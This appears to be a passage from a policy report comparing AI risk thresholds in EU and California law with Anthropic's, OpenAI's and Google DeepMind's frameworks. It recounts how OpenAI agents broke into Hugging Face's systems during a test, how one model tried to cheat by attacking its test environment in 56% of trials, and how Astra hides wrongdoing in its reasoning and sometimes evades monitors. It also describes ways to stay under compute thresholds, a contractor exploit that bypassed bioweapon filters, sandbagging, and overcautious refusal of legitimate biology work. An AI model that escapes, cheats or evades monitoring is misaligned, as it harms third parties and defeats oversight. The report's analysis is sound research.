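A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and that each does only one or two a year. As of June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. They came from 12 developers, which is within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the European code had assumed. Rijo, who reports the count, adds that far fewer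 models are above 10^26.

Those numbers are growing. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European line within months. Even the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast puts 45 models above the American line by the end of 2028, which is more than were above the European line in mid-2025.

### What the count misses

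Algorithmic progress makes any fixed compute threshold less useful. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer could match Osprey's ability with 8 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the original 7.2 × 10^25, and the new model would fall below both thresholds. A fixed threshold therefore covers large models that are no longer exceptional and misses smaller ones that are capable. Raising it would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the capable ones.

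Distillation, or training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, has the same effect without any wait. Suppose another company buys 2 trillion tokens of Osprey's answers and uses them, along with other text, to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the training. Generating the answers took only two operations per parameter for each token, or another 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The European guidelines count both amounts but exclude the compute used to train Osprey itself.

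| Model | Training compute counted in Europe | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey after pre-training | 7.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Osprey after reinforcement learning | 1.12 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Small model distilled from Osprey | 7.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Harrier | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |

The small model would probably be worse than Osprey overall, but it could nearly match Osprey on the tasks that the purchased answers covered. Neither line helps if one of those tasks is dangerous.

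A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute when it runs, such as by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and pick the best. No compute threshold in force counts this. Osprey uses about 8 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes, so an answer with a million tokens of reasoning takes 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Ninety million such answers would use as much compute as Osprey's pre-training, but would not change its legal class. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that thresholds remain useful for finding models that may be highly capable, but do not govern what happens after training.

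*Beyond Training* also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a threshold: spending extra compute at run time, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and growing a small model into a larger one. The European guidelines partly block the last two methods, because a developer that builds a model from existing weights must count the compute used to train those weights.

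But the Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the finished Osprey, that would be about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the systemic-risk threshold for a new model. Useful changes need far less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute for pre-training.

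The last gap is enforcement. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds work only if training advanced models requires large, monitored chip clusters and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. A developer could break the first condition by splitting a training run that exceeds the threshold across many small sites. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, but notes that a lower size limit would make monitoring more intrusive. This gap matters less for current laws, which mostly concern well-known companies that report their own numbers, than for any future rule that a developer would want to evade.

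These objections show that a compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. They give less reason to abandon it as a first filter, since the largest training runs are still worth examining. The threshold is a bigger problem when a legislature uses it as the complete definition of a dangerous model, as California currently does.

### Adding to compute or replacing it

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* agrees with Koessler and colleagues that compute works best as a first filter. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) discusses the option of a hybrid rule based first on compute and then on test results. It also considers statistics on how people use a model after release, which can reflect risk well but are hard to collect. Some researchers it cites would avoid compute thresholds altogether.

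A hybrid would probably have caught Harrier if the compute screen had been set below 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but a screen that low means testing many more harmless models. The federal government's own designation for frontier models avoids this trade-off because it depends on a classified threshold of cyber ability. Other definitions compare each model with the best current ones and also need frequent testing.

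The states already supplement compute with a revenue test, but the test is meant to spare small companies and does little to identify dangerous models. California does not require a safety framework from a company with $400 million in revenue, even if its model is above 10^26 FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to work out.

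The European Commission already has the power to build a hybrid, because the AI Act requires it to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which describes an internal note seen by the news service MLex, the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold in 2026 and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In October, Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25.

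Until the threshold changes, providers can use the rebuttal procedure to have individual models removed from the class. A new model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is unlikely to match the most advanced models of late 2026, and the Commission says it will consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. Its provider can therefore ask for it to be removed, but has to gather the evidence and meet the obligations in the meantime.

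California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and the legislature then decides. Under SB 53, the department must consider whether developers can know before training if the definitions cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold meets all three criteria better than a test of dangerous abilities would, so the department has good reason to keep one even if it changes the number.

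## Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and the thresholds that replaced them

California's law leaves large developers to choose their own capability thresholds. Anthropic had published its own in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023, more than two years before the law took effect. The RSP was the first policy of its kind, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar ones (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy eight times, changing how it defines the tiers and what it promises to do when a model reaches one.

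### From levels to thresholds

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to help someone build a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards or, if it could not, pause development and release. Each set of safeguards was assigned a numbered AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had been hard to choose the right safeguards for models several generations away.

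At first, "ASL-3" could mean either a set of safeguards or a model that needed them. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, kept the term for safeguards and listed the dangerous abilities separately, as capability thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this let the company match safeguards to particular abilities instead of moving a whole model up a level. Anthropic had also found that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, so version 2.0 stopped fixing the tests in advance and instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

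Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crossed it would need safeguards beyond ASL-3.

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold. The main addition was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that read what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous content. In the same month, version 2.2 removed sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the list of thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that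 gets around its safeguards) than through theft.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite of the earlier policy, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had come to think that a fixed list of controls for future models was too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, but the policy does not specify how. ASL-2 and ASL-3 remain as names for safeguards already in use. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans, which do not depend on what its competitors do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

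An argument is more flexible than a checklist but harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. For now, the decision belongs to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Anthropic must publish the reasoning every three to six months in a Risk Report, which covers all its public models and the riskiest of those it uses only internally.

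### The four thresholds

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It has four thresholds, each with a plan for Anthropic and a recommendation for everyone:

| Threshold | What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Keep ASL-3 safeguards or better | Strong argument covering individuals and small teams; safeguards that are hard to jailbreak; precautions against opportunistic theft |
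| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | ASL-3 safeguards or better, over a wider range of uses; advice to governments on detection and response | Strong argument covering well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | Strong argument that the model will not do so, based on limits, monitoring and tests |
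| Automated research in key fields | Replace or dramatically speed up large, top-tier research teams | Research into stronger security; logs of all critical AI development; tests of the model's behaviour; outside review | Strong argument covering states, the company's own insiders and the model itself |

RAND, an American research institute, defines security levels for model weights. One of these, SL4, would protect the weights against theft by state-level attackers. Anthropic's ASL-3 does not aim for that much protection, so for novel weapons Anthropic recommends stronger security to the industry than it promises for its own models.

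The sabotage threshold is partly a risk tier because it depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. A model crosses it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive systems, so the same model could cross it inside an AI company but not in a hospital. The threshold for automated research is the most demanding of the four. A model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", a label that triggers some of Anthropic's other promises.

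None of the four thresholds concerns hacking. Harrier, the invented model that breaks into company networks, would therefore cross none of them unless its owner put it in a position of trust. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions treated cyberattacks as an ability to keep under assessment, not a formal category, and that the 2026 rewrite removed those references, along with radiological and nuclear weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds the omission odd. He understands the argument that hacking alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thinks the company has to deal with hacking in practice.

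### Known weapons and novel ones

CB-1 concerns people with a "basic technical background", which the policy illustrates with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, who would probably fail to make the weapons without help. The weapons already exist, and specialists could in principle make them. The danger is that a model will enable many more people to do so, so the safeguards concentrate on ordinary users. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists the ASL-3 protections: classifiers that outside testers attack for a reward, manual vetting of anyone who gets an exemption, a search for widely available jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the weights. ASL-2 models have little more than training to refuse harmful requests and a channel for reporting flaws.

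CB-2 concerns groups that already have money and trained scientists. Until May 2026, a model met this threshold if it could "significantly help" such a group with a weapon capable of far more damage than COVID-19 caused. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic model, gives the example of a moderately resourced team with expert backing.

Version 3.3, on 26 May 2026, replaced this with a test of substitution. A model now meets CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team must be able to do the whole job with the model, without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have had to recruit from a pool of perhaps a few hundred. Anthropic has in mind a program with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from top universities. The comparison assumes that the best AI models otherwise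 available are those of 2023, so small gains from one model to the next still add up.

Under the new wording, the weapon needs to be only at least as destructive as COVID-19, rather than far more destructive, but the model must provide much more help. For example, a model might cut a team's work from three years to one but leave the team to find a specialist for the hardest part. Because that help is significant, the model could have met the old test if the weapon was destructive enough, but it does not meet the new one.

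Anthropic said the change would "better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz accepts that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its new model, Claude Mythos 5, concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors, and that it did not cross CB-2. The first finding would have come very close to meeting the threshold under the old wording, although whether the weapons could be far worse than COVID-19 would have remained an open question. Mowshowitz thinks companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when a decision under it is pending.

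### How Anthropic placed its models

The cheapest tests are sets of questions about biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* documents that most of the public multiple-choice ones are saturated. Anthropic described the same problem, which it called a "zone of ambiguity", when it announced version 3.0. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

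An uplift trial is more direct. Researchers give one group an AI model and another only the usual tools, then compare how many people in each group complete the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly change how many participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best evidence against assuming that a model with high scores on biology questions will make a beginner competent in the laboratory. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing what has gone wrong, and written answers help only partly with either.

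The trial is weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 because it used systems about a year older than Mythos 5. A trial of that size can also miss a modest effect. Its participants were novices, so the results bear on CB-1 but hardly at all on CB-2, where the users already know how to work in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of its own, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Mowshowitz mentions another figure from Anthropic's August report, a 1.42x uplift in a study of 2025 models. A gain of that size does not worry him much, but he would worry about a tenfold gain, or about people becoming able to do things they could not do at all.

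For CB-2, Anthropic relies mostly on expert red-teaming. Specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful that help was. Their judgements are partly subjective, but they cover things that a question-and-answer test misses, such as whether the model chooses a sensible plan. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, fell short partly because it was poor at judging how complex an experiment should be.

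In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups developing novel weapons. In June it judged that Mythos 5 could give them significant uplift. It treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities and placed it below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

Anthropic nevertheless applied safeguards for both kinds of weapon. It released the model in two forms with the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and the public got Claude Fable 5, which has extra classifiers for biology and chemistry. When one detects a sensitive request, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic justified this in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* by saying that the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. It admitted that the filters also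 catch legitimate work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic's determination relied on the judgement of experts, possibly fewer than ten, that the model fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test of RNA sequence design, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a budget of one million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability. They were most concerned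 that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outside testers an early version of the model to assess other risks.

### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. According to an article carried by Webull, the report rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones.

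According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the risk from novel weapons by multiplying three probabilities: that a given hostile group makes a serious attempt (1% to 10%), that the attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 (1% to 10%), and that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape within a decade (5% to 20%). For one group, the product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500. For ten such groups, the risk is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, the low and high figures that Mowshowitz quotes.

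He considers even the high figure too low, partly because there have been so many accidents with dangerous materials. His stronger objection is that the second probability depends on how much the AI helps. If a model raised the chance of success from 10% to 30%, the high estimate would triple to 6% per decade. The estimate therefore cannot be used to determine how dangerous a model is, because calculating it requires already having an answer to that question.

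The report also disclosed that some safeguards had not been running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 classifiers, until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find the exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the low-skilled attackers that CB-1 describes.

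Anthropic then used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to review everything the contractors had typed. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a handful of conversations that could have had either harmless or harmful uses, but no clear misuse. This is reasonably reassuring about the 133 million exchanges, provided that Sonnet 5 missed little, but less so about the safeguards in general. Anthropic concluded that other gaps of the same kind had become more likely.

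In a second failure, involving a stronger model, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological content. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes.

These failures led Anthropic to raise a published risk rating. In February it had called the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", without considering the contractor platforms. It now says the risk at that time was low. A capability threshold could not have reflected this change, because the models' abilities were the same under both ratings.

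Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers attempts to misuse the company's models that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Biological misuse is one of the report's seven categories. Only one of the cases involved Fable or a Mythos model.

### Whether the rewrite weakened the commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund read this as an implied promise to pause, which version 3.0 of the policy removed. They were at first rather negative about the change, because a company that promises to pause damages its reputation if it then carries on. They expect a weaker reaction if a company that has made no such promise reports that the risk is unacceptable and announces a release anyway.

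Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, Washington had shifted its attention to competitiveness and growth, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND calls SL5, the level above SL4, "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead. It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

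Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite but was giving his own views, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The old text included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, though he accepts that readers could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise. According to Williams and Freund, the warning in the 2023 version covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

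The old promise was weaker than it looked, and the new one is weaker still, as the weapons thresholds show. Under version 2.1, a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program would have required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Under version 3.4, if a model can replace world-leading specialists, Anthropic must apply safeguards "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Security against states is now listed among the recommendations. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic was still protecting its weights at ASL-3 in August and treating attacks by states as out of scope.

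Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development and release until it can make a strong argument for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If its competitors all have strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are as good. "Highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated research, so a model that crossed only CB-2 would trigger neither promise. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

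Williams and Freund ended up more positive than they began. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and they think it is better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in the policy that the company would not honour. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. The public loses the promise but gets Risk Reports and a published list of safety goals, though Anthropic can miss those goals without breaking the policy.

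The August report is good evidence that this trade has some value. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had failed to cover 50,000 people for eleven months, which few companies would volunteer. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, wrote that he had been wrong. But a report does not restrict what Anthropic does, and Anthropic still writes it and decides what to remove. An outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can ask for a review at other times but did not do so in August.

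### Whether the test leans towards "not crossed"

The other criticism is about where CB-2 is set. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, starts from the decision to give Mythos 5 the protections meant for a threshold it had not crossed. It argues that showing a model has crossed a threshold defined by a finished weapon requires evidence about every step, so a single missing or doubtful step is enough for a verdict of "not crossed". Nobody can ethically run the whole process as a test, so some doubt always remains.

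Suppose the work has five stages, and each has a test that correctly recognizes a capable model 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that is capable at all five stages will pass all five tests only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). In the other 41% of cases, evaluators who require a pass on every test will wrongly conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. Adding a sixth stage makes it more likely that they will miss a dangerous model. The verdicts on the Mythos models fit this pattern, since they depended on weaknesses in judgement and planning rather than a general lack of ability.

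The essay proposes to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. A company could define these levels using measurable quantities, such as the time people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how often an expert has to correct the model. It would choose the trigger in advance and have to justify not acting once the model reached it.

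Anthropic's policy and practice suggest that it adds safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has crossed a threshold. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 while unsure whether the model required them, and it put biology filters on Fable 5 even though it judged the model to be below CB-2. In 2024 it also required itself to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic would have struggled to show that Mythos 5 was far from CB-2, because it found the judgement so unclear.

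Precaution removes much of the practical harm from a mistaken verdict. If Anthropic had declared that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, its plan would have required wider filters, which Fable 5 already had, and some advice to governments. The rewrite has made it easier to admit that a model has crossed, so the incentive that Williams and Freund describe should be weaker now. But Anthropic can also remove any safeguard that it adds at its own discretion, and a verdict of "not crossed" gives governments and other companies less reason to act. Warning levels would help with both problems, but they would also cause some false alarms.

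Version 3.4 suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible for automated research, but it makes no such suggestion for weapons.

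## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for hacking, but Anthropic does not. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level the company defines. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

The definition comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy that dates from December 2023. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025 and still used its definitions when it classified Astra. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, after three earlier versions published since May 2024.

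### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI rates a model High in a category if the model's abilities significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if they create a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher threshold than California's for catastrophic risk. Version 1 also had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI dropped them because it had not used them in its decisions.

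| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them unaided, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal |
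| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer, compared with 2024 | Does research better than any human scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

OpenAI tracks a category only if it can measure the ability and the harm would be new, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Five other abilities are "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting levels for them. One is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Another is help with nuclear weapons, which OpenAI says nobody can fully study outside a classified setting.

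OpenAI tracked persuasion in version 1 but removed the category in version 2 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and needed solutions from society as a whole. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but does not think this excuses OpenAI. OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. It published this document in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's law and the European code.

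The two levels differ most in when safeguards are due. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before release and must protect the model from theft during development. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, safeguards are due during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In Version 2, OpenAI did not specify those safeguards and said it would halt further development until it had.

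OpenAI decides on a model's level in stages. For each automated test, the company sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score which suggests that a model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory trials. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

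### Treating a model as High without proof

In June 2025, OpenAI said that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests, in each of which a model must either work out what went wrong in laboratory work or supply know-how that specialists rarely write down. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some of these questions, so it also calculates an adjusted score that counts every refusal as correct.

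| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Adjusted for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's adjusted score is above the threshold on three of the four tests. On the know-how test, it is above only because of the adjustment. Astra's score there is equivalent to 38 right answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. It would have needed to get 10 of those 16 right to reach 80%, and nobody knows whether it could. OpenAI also suspects that this test and the one on unpublished protocols are saturated. Astra is therefore clearly above the threshold only on the virology test, and it is clearly below on published protocols.

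This is weak evidence that a beginner with Astra could make a weapon, and OpenAI says that further laboratory trials may change its conclusion. The trial with 153 novices found no significant benefit from the models of mid-2025, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But such trials take months, and if OpenAI insisted on proof before adding safeguards, it would have to release its models without them in the meantime. The precaution seems right to me for a lab in that position. One drawback is that Astra is slightly more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to refuse harmless biology questions.

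OpenAI reversed the burden of proof for Critical. It ran four tests of biological design, such as predicting how changes to a protein alter its function. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, coming closest with 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. However, OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, found that Astra was the first model to generate designable proteins within the limits of SecureBio's task.

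### How Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. GPT-5.6 Sol was also High. OpenAI has since retired the two tests it used for that level, an internal hacking contest and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench, because its models had saturated them.

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, it believed that Astra met the definition of that level.

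One piece of evidence was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting. OpenAI did not fully trust this result because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

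OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, both widely used and well defended. Astra had the source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but that copy lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked it to attack the official release. Astra broke into that version after another 12 hours. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

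The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On a strict reading, the case for Critical is incomplete, because the definition refers to flaws of all severities in *many* hardened critical systems and OpenAI's experts describe success against two. But Irregular tested Astra without internet access, so its results are weaker evidence against the designation than they look. A model that can take over a current browser in two days without advice is close enough to the definition that a lack of more examples would have been a poor reason to delay safeguards.

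### What OpenAI did at Critical

Shortly before the Astra finding, OpenAI had a serious accident with a different model. During a hacking test, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

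OpenAI responded to both events together. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI also stopped work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls.

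It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It had not specified a Critical standard when it found that Astra might be Critical, so the promise, read strictly, required it to stop all development of the model until it had. OpenAI could answer that on 7 August it had only failed to rule Critical out, and that it wrote new requirements within weeks and paused whatever did not meet them. By the time it formally declared Astra Critical, the largest run had already restarted. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to revise the document before any model reached this level. Instead, it announced a revision eleven days after the first warning and released Astra under the 2025 definitions.

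The pauses were a burden to OpenAI, and so is the new monitoring. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The monitoring applies to all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and, since 7 August, to every use of Astra with tools.

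For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face accident by giving models extremely hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

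Monitoring is less reliable with Astra than it was before, so OpenAI is relying more on Astra to behave well. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Selected users get more of Astra's hacking abilities through a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue. Security teams often need a sample attack to prove that a flaw is real, and Astra completes 92% of such requests within the programme but only 2.4% outside it. In a separate test of advanced hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5%, even with Daybreak Blue access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its limits on Astra will also block some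 legitimate work by agencies and businesses.

### Google DeepMind's levels and early warnings

Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels" (CCLs), the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. For each CCL, it recommends a level of security based on RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

| Domain | Critical capability level | Security level |
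|---|---|---|
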